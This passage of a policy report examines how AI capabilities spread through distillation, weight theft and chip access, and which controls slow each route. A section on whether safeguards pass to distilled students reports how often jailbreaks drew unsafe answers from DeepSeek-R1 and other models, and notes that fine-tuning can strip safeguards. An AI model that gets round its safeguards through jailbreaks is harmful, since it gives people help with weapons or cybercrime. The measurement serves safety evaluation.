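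advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25. A correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely. Over about 10,000 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. This stage used no examples of another model's reasoning. DeepSeek then trained the model further to make its writing more readable, which produced R1.

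DeepSeek made smaller models by generating 800,000 examples with R1 and fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on them. It trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead, to compare the two methods.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Advanced science questions | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
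| 32-billion-weight model, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| 32-billion-weight model, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| 1.5-billion-weight model, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The 32-billion-weight student scored within about nine points of a teacher with roughly 20 times as many weights. The tiny student beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but was far behind it on science and programming. Like the 2023 imitations, it could do well on a narrow task, so its mathematics score is a poor guide to its general ability. DeepSeek made these measurements itself, but it published the weights of all the distilled models, so anyone can repeat the tests.

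The 2025 students did much better than the 2023 students partly because they began as stronger models, and partly because DeepSeek could train them on R1's full reasoning. A company distilling a rival's model would usually get less of its reasoning. Guo and colleagues concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning. A developer can also combine the two methods, first training the student on a teacher's examples and then using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek expected this to improve its small models considerably but left it to others to try.

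### Did DeepSeek learn from OpenAI?

DeepSeek's experiments show that distillation works, but they don't show whether R1 itself relied much on American models. According to Just Security, an online forum on national security law, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models despite the company's restrictions.

DeepSeek gives a different account. Guo and colleagues write that they trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of that training. They acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. Their statement covers V3-Base's first and largest stage of training, on general text, but not every later use of data.

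To show that a model could learn to reason without copying o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, DeepSeek also trained a small Qwen model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score to 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. This is good evidence, but it does not rule out that DeepSeek used answers from older OpenAI models, and nobody outside the company has been able to examine its full training data.

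### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic linked one campaign to Moonshot AI because details of the requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its new model.

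Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in June. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, brings the figures together:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
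| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

SCSP points out that nobody has independently verified these counts. Even accurate counts would not measure what a company learned. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to make its small models from R1, more than five times the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to it. Those exchanges could therefore have supplied only a modest part of a training set that size, though DeepSeek may also have used other American models or exchanges with Claude that Anthropic missed. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would be enough for a very large training set if most of them were useful.

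In September 2026 three US agencies, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA, made a broader claim in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

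The advisory gives official support to the companies' complaints, but some of its dates are inconsistent. It lists the American models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek had released the original V3 and R1 by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of these models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give.

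The NSA, CISA and FBI also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure would understate DeepSeek's spending even without distillation, because it covers only the official training of V3 and not the earlier research and experiments.

The most open evidence comes from the developers' own publications. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a November 2026 article, which The Straits Times carried as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from o1 and turning them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers wrote in April 2025 that they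 had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

These documents show that Chinese companies and universities train on the outputs of American models, and that some say so openly. Since the examples mostly concern smaller models and particular skills, they are weaker evidence about how companies trained their best models. They also don't confirm Anthropic's counts.

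### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models. Anthropic makes a somewhat weaker claim, that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. American companies and the US government both have an interest in this conclusion, because if Chinese developers owe their success to distillation, their progress is not evidence that American controls on chip exports have failed.

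Toner thinks distillation probably helps but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers follow American ones so quickly. She considers several other factors at least as important, including the developers' own innovations and other kinds of theft. In 2023, for example, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner relied on public information and testified in April 2026, before the accusation against Alibaba and the agencies' advisory. The agencies may have secret evidence that would change her mind, but nobody outside government can assess it.

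The scale of the campaigns shows that the companies wanted the data, but not how much worse their models would have been without it. A company could use distillation for every model it trains, as the agencies claim, and still get most of its models' ability from its own work, as Toner believes. For example, the agencies say that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. But Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so this data could have affected only the last weeks of training. It might have improved particular skills a good deal, but Moonshot must already have had a strong model.

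The timing of China's progress also counts somewhat against distillation as the main cause. SCSP estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, on an index that combines many tests, fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. It read these values off a chart. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or around the start of the campaigns that the agencies describe, and the gap widened during them. SCSP warns that "Convergence does not establish causation". Developers may have used American outputs before late 2024, and the gap might have widened further without the campaigns.

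Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. According to The Straits Times, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The regulators said they were willing to act if a case amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no specific commitments. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor in the narrower gap, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason.

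Moonshot AI has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on its researchers' papers.

### What would settle the dispute?

If distillation were the main reason for China's progress, Chinese models should fall further behind when American companies make distillation harder. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new safeguards had reduced the data taken from Claude by about 90 to 99 percent. Nobody has verified the figure independently, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects.

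It is too early to see how Anthropic's safeguards have affected the lag between open and closed models. A model released this autumn could have been trained on data that its developer collected months earlier. Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking covers only one model and one skill, so it can't show the safeguards' effect.

Developers may also have switched to another teacher model. IBTimes UK describes unverified reports from anonymous sources that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI then relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their newest models. If the reports are true, the lag might stay the same even if distillation matters a great deal, because the developers would have lost Claude but kept distilling from another model.

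A company could get the clearest answer by training two copies of the same model with the same amount of computation, one with outputs from American models and one without, and comparing them on private tests. DeepSeek ran a small version of this experiment when it compared distillation with reinforcement learning, but it used its own model as the teacher. Only the accused companies could run the test on their real training data, and they have little reason to publish a result that shows they depend on a rival.

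If all the leading American developers cut extraction sharply at about the same time, outsiders would get some evidence of how much Chinese developers depend on it. The next generation of Chinese models should then fall clearly behind if the agencies are right, most of all in skills that the campaigns targeted, such as programming and the use of software tools, whereas the lag should grow only a little if Toner is right. But the test would work only if little else changed. In November 2026 the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, so a longer lag in 2027 could be due to either the chip restrictions or the cut in extraction.

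### Do safeguards pass to the student?

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Anthropic warned in February that models distilled from Claude would lack such safeguards and could help people develop weapons or commit cybercrime, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reported. The Frontier Model Forum also claims, without giving test results, that distilled models keep strong programming abilities but learn "little, if any" of the original model's safety training.

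The best direct evidence suggests that broad imitation, at least, carries over some of the original model's safety behavior. Gudibande and colleagues tested models trained to imitate ChatGPT on a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out offensive text. The more ChatGPT conversations a model had trained on, the less offensive its writing became, because it had learned to decline much as ChatGPT did.

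These findings are compatible if a student mainly learns what its examples contain. The conversations that people posted online covered many subjects and included some refusals. A developer that asks a teacher only for help with mathematics and programming will collect few refusals, so its student has little chance to learn to refuse. The student also cannot inherit a filter that runs outside the teacher, such as a separate program that blocks dangerous questions before they reach it.

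Tests of DeepSeek's models show that a lot can depend on such a filter. Guo and colleagues asked several models 1,120 risky questions, then asked them again with jailbreaks, wording designed to get around a model's safety training. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions | Unsafe answers with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 without its filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
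| DeepSeek-R1 with its filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

DeepSeek's own service applies the filter to R1, but the downloadable weights don't include it. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that DeepSeek's models complied with most openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, while the American models it tested complied with far fewer.

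Neither set of tests shows that distillation caused the weakness. DeepSeek denies deliberately training V3-Base on OpenAI's outputs, and its models may simply have had less safety training than American ones. To establish whether distillation was the cause, researchers would have to test the same student model before and after distillation, with and without refusals among the examples, and compare it with its teacher.

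The safeguards an open-weight model inherits from its teacher may not last. Guo and colleagues warn that further fine-tuning of a public model could weaken its built-in protections. Even if a student had learned every one of its teacher's refusals, someone with the weights could still train them away.

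## Which controls act on which route?

A control can slow a route only if that route depends on what the control withholds. Restricting access to a product affects adoption. Guarding a model's weights and outputs mainly affects copying, while withholding equipment, methods and skilled people affects both copying and independent invention. Britain tried most of these measures during the Industrial Revolution to keep its textile machinery, then the best in the world, from spreading abroad.

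### Britain's bans on artisans and machines

From 1718, British law punished anyone who enticed a skilled worker to practise his trade abroad. A worker who ignored an official order to come home could lose his property and his rights as a subject. Foreign governments recruited such workers anyway. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, who was born near Manchester, spent decades finding English workmen, tools and samples for the French government. Parliament responded by banning the export of cotton and linen machinery from 1774, and later extended the ban to plans and models of textile machines and to equipment for metalworking, papermaking and other trades. It let artisans leave freely from 1824 and lifted the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

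The best-known leak came through Samuel Slater. At 14 he became an apprentice to Jedediah Strutt, a Derbyshire mill owner and former partner of Richard Arkwright, who developed the water-powered spinning frame. Slater learned how to build the machines and run a mill, and in 1789 he sailed to New York, having memorized the designs. A Rhode Island firm, Almy & Brown, had already bought a spinning frame of Arkwright's type but could not get it to work. Slater told the owners it was useless as it stood and built new machines with the help of local ironworkers. He adjusted the designs to suit American conditions and had some of the machines running by 1791.

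Almy & Brown had a specimen and money, but they still needed someone who had done the work, as did most builders of the TEA laser in the 1970s. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* notes that foreign buyers of British machines or designs often made little progress without experienced engineers. The ban on emigration therefore restricted the people these buyers needed, but it was very hard to enforce because a customs officer who could find a spinning frame in a ship's hold had no way to see what a passenger knew.

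*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) uses the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated the bans, to show that the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable over time. After 1824, for example, a mechanic could legally go abroad to build a spinning machine, but his employer could not ship one. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short commentary on Jeremy's article, exporters could buy insurance against discovery. The commentary also describes how the technology moved from artisans' skills into machine tools, which made hardware and blueprints more important and people less so. A government may therefore have to change what it controls as a technology matures.

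The bans failed to keep the technology in Britain, but they may have delayed its spread. Nobody knows how many artisans stayed at home because of the law. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, a study of the Philadelphia region, Jeremy concluded that market forces, technical constraints, and efforts to help or hinder the transfer determined which British machines Americans acquired and when.

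### Matching the controls on AI to the routes

Modern controls on AI also act on different things that a recipient needs.

| Control | What it withholds | Route it slows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to a model | Use of the model | Adoption | Another developer may offer a similar model |
| Security for weights | The file itself | Adoption through theft, and copying | Some staff need access to the file |
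| Limits on outputs | Examples to train on | Copying | Paying customers need answers too |
| Chip export controls | Computation | Copying and independent invention | Chips are available from other sources |
| Secrecy about methods and vetting of staff | Know-how | Copying and independent invention | Researchers publish and change jobs |

Weight security appears under two routes because someone who steals a model's weights can both run the model and distil it, without the limits an ordinary customer faces.

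Once somebody has demonstrated a capability, none of these controls can hide that it is possible. A company selling a model has to show customers what it can do, and they see this for themselves when they use it. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning but published results showing that the model did better when it spent longer thinking. Other developers then knew that training models to reason this way was worth paying for.

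An inventor can withhold that knowledge only by hiding the achievement, which means giving up most of its commercial value. Even then, someone else may invent the same thing independently. In the early 1970s, British government mathematicians worked out public-key cryptography, a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. They kept it secret until 1997, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who did not know about the British work, published the idea in the United States in 1976.

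### Restricting access to the strongest models

A developer that keeps its model weights private can choose its customers. It may offer a new model first to a few vetted organisations, then to more customers, and finally to the public with filters that block dangerous requests. It can also let approved security researchers use abilities that it blocks for everyone else.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to selected organisations, including large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used programs, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

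The owner of a model can refuse a customer or cut one off immediately, which is one of the stronger controls on adoption. This control is less reliable when the model is on general sale and the owner wants to exclude only some people, because millions of strangers are harder to supervise than a small group of known customers. Anthropic does not sell Claude to Chinese companies, but it says that several of them used it extensively through fraudulent accounts.

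Restricted access stops working as a control once a comparable model is available elsewhere. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and argues for more caution about AI, reports that China is expected to have a model as good as Claude Mythos within months. If the Chinese developer publishes the model's weights, Anthropic's choice of customers will no longer determine who has such abilities. In the meantime, small companies that Anthropic has not selected must defend their software with weaker tools.

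### Guarding weights, methods and people

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights. It proposes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
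|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

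Nevo and colleagues recommended that developers keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and test their defences with simulated attacks. They thought developers could make many improvements quickly, but that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require government help.

The size of the file also helps the defender. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes. A three-terabyte file would take less than seven hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take about four weeks, giving the developer far more time to notice it. A model's answers are short pieces of text, so the developer can set such a limit without making the model useless.

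Some developers have since adopted measures of this kind. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that more than one employee authorise certain kinds of access to the weights. It said these were meant to stop most attackers but not the most sophisticated, such as a state that had made the theft a priority. Google DeepMind's safety framework has referred to RAND's levels since 2025. Outsiders cannot easily check how well either company's defences work, and a company that has avoided theft may not have faced a determined attacker.

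None of the thefts that Toner lists involved a leading model's weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential information, much of it about the company's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to American AI developers. Toner thinks chip designs are of limited use to a thief without access to an advanced factory, and nearly all such factories belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Using training data doesn't require such a factory, so the data may be more useful to a rival developer.

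Methods are the hardest of these to guard. Toner points out that an important method may fit into a single sentence, and that researchers often carry such knowledge in their heads from one employer to another. Limits on outgoing data do not prevent this. British customs officers had much the same problem with artisans, but the United States, unlike Britain then, does not forbid engineers to leave. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not let employers enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor.

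State employment laws may discourage AI companies from vetting and monitoring employees who handle sensitive secrets, and Toner wants Congress to make this easier. But she warns against broad measures aimed at immigrants, because American AI companies depend heavily on researchers from abroad. If such measures caused those researchers to leave for other countries, the researchers would take their tacit knowledge with them.

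### Withholding chips

A leading developer needs tens of thousands of advanced chips to train a model, which only a few companies can make, so chips are easier to control than knowledge. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The restrictions slow both copying and independent invention, because a developer needs computation whether it trains on another model's outputs or develops its own methods. They have less effect on adoption, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

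American rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Whether the rules cover a chip also depends on other features, such as how fast it can exchange data with its memory.

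In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, relaxed its policy on somewhat older chips such as Nvidia's H200. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS would review licence applications to sell such chips to China case by case if they had a TPP below 21,000, rather than presume that it should refuse them. But Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026) reported in May that none of the ten approved Chinese buyers had received an H200. According to 80,000 Hours, this was because the Chinese government had told its AI companies to hold off on buying the chips in order to protect its own chip industry.

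Smuggling is another gap. 80,000 Hours describes one network that moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. It also reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent after Malaysia began to require export permits. This suggests that enforcement can work, though some of the trade may have moved to other countries. Enforcement can also be slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), the Treasury secretary complained in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict the company.

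### The rule on rented chips

A company can train a model without owning chips by renting time on them in a data centre in another country, and many Chinese companies have done so in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited by Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

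For several years, the law was unclear on whether export controls covered renting out computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that they did not, because the customer received no goods, software or technology.

BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that they know provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that were already providing this much to such companies must get a licence within 90 days. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,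 where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion.

The threshold equals about 750 H100 chips. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, these chips could train GPT-3 in about 12 days. But a training run of 10²⁶ operations, more than 300 times as large, would take them over ten years. The rule therefore allows modest rentals but makes it much harder to train a leading model on rented chips.

It is too early to know how well the rule will work. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS had the authority to issue it, since the bureau had earlier asked Congress for this power. BIS says that renting chips to Chinese companies already broke the rules in some cases, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this will surprise many companies in the region. China could also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s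 best option to contain chip row*, and China could again restrict exports of the rare-earth minerals that American manufacturers need.

### Do the controls create a rival industry?

The main objection to chip controls is that they encourage China to make its own chips. President Trump said in November 2026 that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026). Some British manufacturers made a similar argument against the machinery bans. American history offers some support for it. The United States cut off its own trade with Britain in 1807, and many of the roughly 50 cotton-yarn mills it had by 1810 began in response. But those mills also needed people like Slater who knew how to build the machines.

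Chinese chip makers have gained customers. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers' share of China's market for AI servers will fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, leaving Chinese suppliers with nearly 80 percent. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Both forecasts could be right if they measure different things. A share of the 2026 server market in China leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or bought in earlier years, and the American chips may also be faster.

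Market share is also a poor measure of how many advanced chips China can make. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, although Taiwanese factories make most of the chips for American companies. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces, and it is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips this year.

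The ban on selling chips gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market, but the ban on selling equipment limits what they can make for it. The objection would be much stronger without the equipment ban. It is hard to tell how much of China's progress either ban has caused, because China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before 2022 and discouraged purchases of the H200 even when the United States allowed them. The controls may become less effective if China learns to make the missing equipment. Kemp found with centrifuges that export controls do little to stop a country that can make its own parts.

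As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang argued that the United States would do better to sell China more chips and keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Dependence gives a supplier leverage, but the chips would also let those developers train stronger models, and Nvidia would profit from the sales.

### Measures against distillation

Distillation requires different controls because it does not require access to the weights. The model's owner can hide the model's full reasoning, look for usage patterns that suggest someone is collecting training data, and close the accounts involved. But the owner still has to give customers useful answers, and any answer may help train another model. Toner also warns that stricter monitoring will block some legitimate customers.

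No company can see the whole problem. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud service as well as directly from Anthropic, and *Adversarial Distillation* notes that Amazon promises not to share its customers' questions and answers with the models' developers. Developers could learn more by comparing what they have detected. They already share some information, but Toner reports that their lawyers advise caution because competitors who cooperate too closely may break antitrust law. She wants the Justice Department to clarify what it allows.

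The White House concluded in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It said the government would help companies defend themselves and look for ways to hold those responsible to account. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. If enacted, the bill would direct the government to identify and punish the companies involved.

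In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to sanction Chinese firms whose distillation amounted to theft and to put them on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. The Straits Times reports that some Chinese developers have since asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs. This suggests they take the dispute seriously, but it doesn't show that they have stopped distilling foreign models.

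It is doubtful that distillation is theft under American law. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, considers the possible grounds:

- Copyright protects a model's software code, which distillation does not copy. It generally does not protect text that an AI system wrote without enough human involvement.
- A patent protects an invention such as a particular method, and distilling a model does not by itself use a patented method.
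- Trade-secret law protects information that its owner has tried to keep secret, while a model gives its answers to anyone with an account.

Distillation often breaks the contract a customer accepts when opening an account, but that is not theft. Sokhansanj thinks the most promising law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, using a system for a forbidden purpose has generally not been enough to break this law. But a company might break it by using false identities to regain access after the owner has excluded it. On this view, the offence lies in how the company got access, not in training a model on the answers.

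Sokhansanj also warns against creating a new property right in a model's outputs. The leading developers trained their models on other people's writing and used published research, and such a right would let them stop others from learning from their models. Distillation is normal in the industry. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. A broad ban on distillation could therefore harm American developers, including those who make small open models. Anthropic and OpenAI stand to gain from stronger protection, but they bear most of the cost of developing the models that others copy.

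Sanctions are also limited because they punish a company without removing what it has already learned. If the United States sanctioned Moonshot AI, people who had already downloaded the weights of Kimi K3 would still have them.

### What the release of open weights removes

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, three of the controls no longer work for that model. The developer cannot choose who uses it, the weights are no longer secret, and nobody can limit the model's outputs or stop others from training on them.

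Governments have found it hard to fit open weights into export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement that covered only the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The government never enforced the rule. BIS formally removed it in November 2026, in the same document that restricted rented chips, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so weight security now depends mainly on the companies.

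Chip controls still have some effect after a model is released, because a company needs many chips to serve millions of customers or train a successor. Secrecy about methods can also slow anyone who wants to train a similar model. But a small group that wants to run one copy can rent a few chips, and controls that start at hundreds of chips are not meant to stop it.

Singh reports that American policymakers have also discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, and *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) describes a possible rule that would make American companies disclose when they use Chinese models. Such measures could reduce adoption by American companies but would not affect people in other countries who download the same models.

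## How long do controls delay the spread of AI, and what is the delay worth?

Controls on chips become less effective over time because training a model with a given ability takes steadily less computing power. A developer with too few chips to train such a model this year may have enough in two or three years without buying any more.

### Why a given capability gets cheaper

The cost of training an AI system to a given level of performance falls partly because chips improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years. Developers also find better training methods and data, so they need less computation for the same result. Training a program to label the photographs in a standard test with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by nearly three quarters a year on average.

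Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of rising compute efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that any given budget buys better performance. Leaders' large budgets also go further, so leaders tend to reach new capabilities first while older ones spread.

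Suppose a capability costs C to train when the first developer reaches it, and the cost then falls by a factor of r each year. A developer with a budget of B can afford it after t years:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

If the capability costs $100 million at first, its cost falls to $1 million in about 4.2 years (ln(100)/ln(3)) at a threefold decline per year, or about 2.6 years at a sixfold decline. The table shows both effects for three developers at the sixfold rate.

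| Training budget | When the developer can afford the capability | What the same budget buys after 2.6 years, at the original cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | At once | A $10 billion training run |
| $10 million | After 1.3 years | A $1 billion training run |
| $1 million | After 2.6 years | A $100 million training run |

The smallest developer can now do what the largest could at the start, but the largest is still as far ahead as before. This simple version assumes that budgets stay the same and everyone gets the better methods. In practice, the leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and now publish less about their methods, which widens their lead. The lead narrows if performance reaches a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader can gain little by spending more on them.

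Whether the gap closes also depends on how one measures it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leader and a follower whose effective computation, which includes gains in efficiency, grows each year by a factor of b for the leader and a smaller factor, a, for the follower. If performance has a maximum, such as 100 percent on a test, both eventually approach it and the gap shrinks toward zero. If performance rises with the logarithm of computation, the gap after t years is t × log(b/a), which keeps growing.

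Both descriptions can fit the same ability. A model that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time is only 0.9 percentage points better than one that succeeds 99 percent of the time, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes. Misuse often depends on whether a model is good enough to help with a particular attack. Once a cheap model is good enough, the leader's further progress does not make that model less dangerous, although a better model may help people defend themselves.

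### How uncertain is the rate?

Researchers agree that the computation needed for a given ability is falling, but not on how fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability extra computation adds when the methods stay the same, and attributes the rest of the progress to better methods and data. The computation needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year among the most capable models, and about ninefold among the models that made the best use of their computation. Both estimates are very uncertain, mainly because the three Llama families gave different answers.

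*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes a more direct approach. For each of several levels of ability, it plots the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model, and measures how fast the required computation fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. But the rates for individual levels ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold, because each was based on only a few models. After considering other research, the analyst estimated a rate of 20-fold.

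Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the *Rosetta Stone* study, objected that the method's results were too scattered to be reliable. He also thought it would exaggerate progress, because developers prepare newer models for the tests and because many newer models reason at length before answering, which moves some of the cost from training to use. But he agreed that the older estimate of threefold a year, which covers only the first stage of training, is too low for developers who are catching up. For the year to September 2026, he predicted a roughly 13-fold fall and the analyst predicted a 20-fold fall. Their forecasts are hard to check because the index they used has since changed. A DeepSeek model scored 66 on the index in 2025, while the best closed model in mid-2026 scored only 60.

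Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author guesses about tenfold. The last column below applies each rate to a capability that initially costs $100 million, assuming constant chip prices.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Range | Years until the capability costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older estimate, first stage of training only | 3-fold | Not given here | 4.2 |
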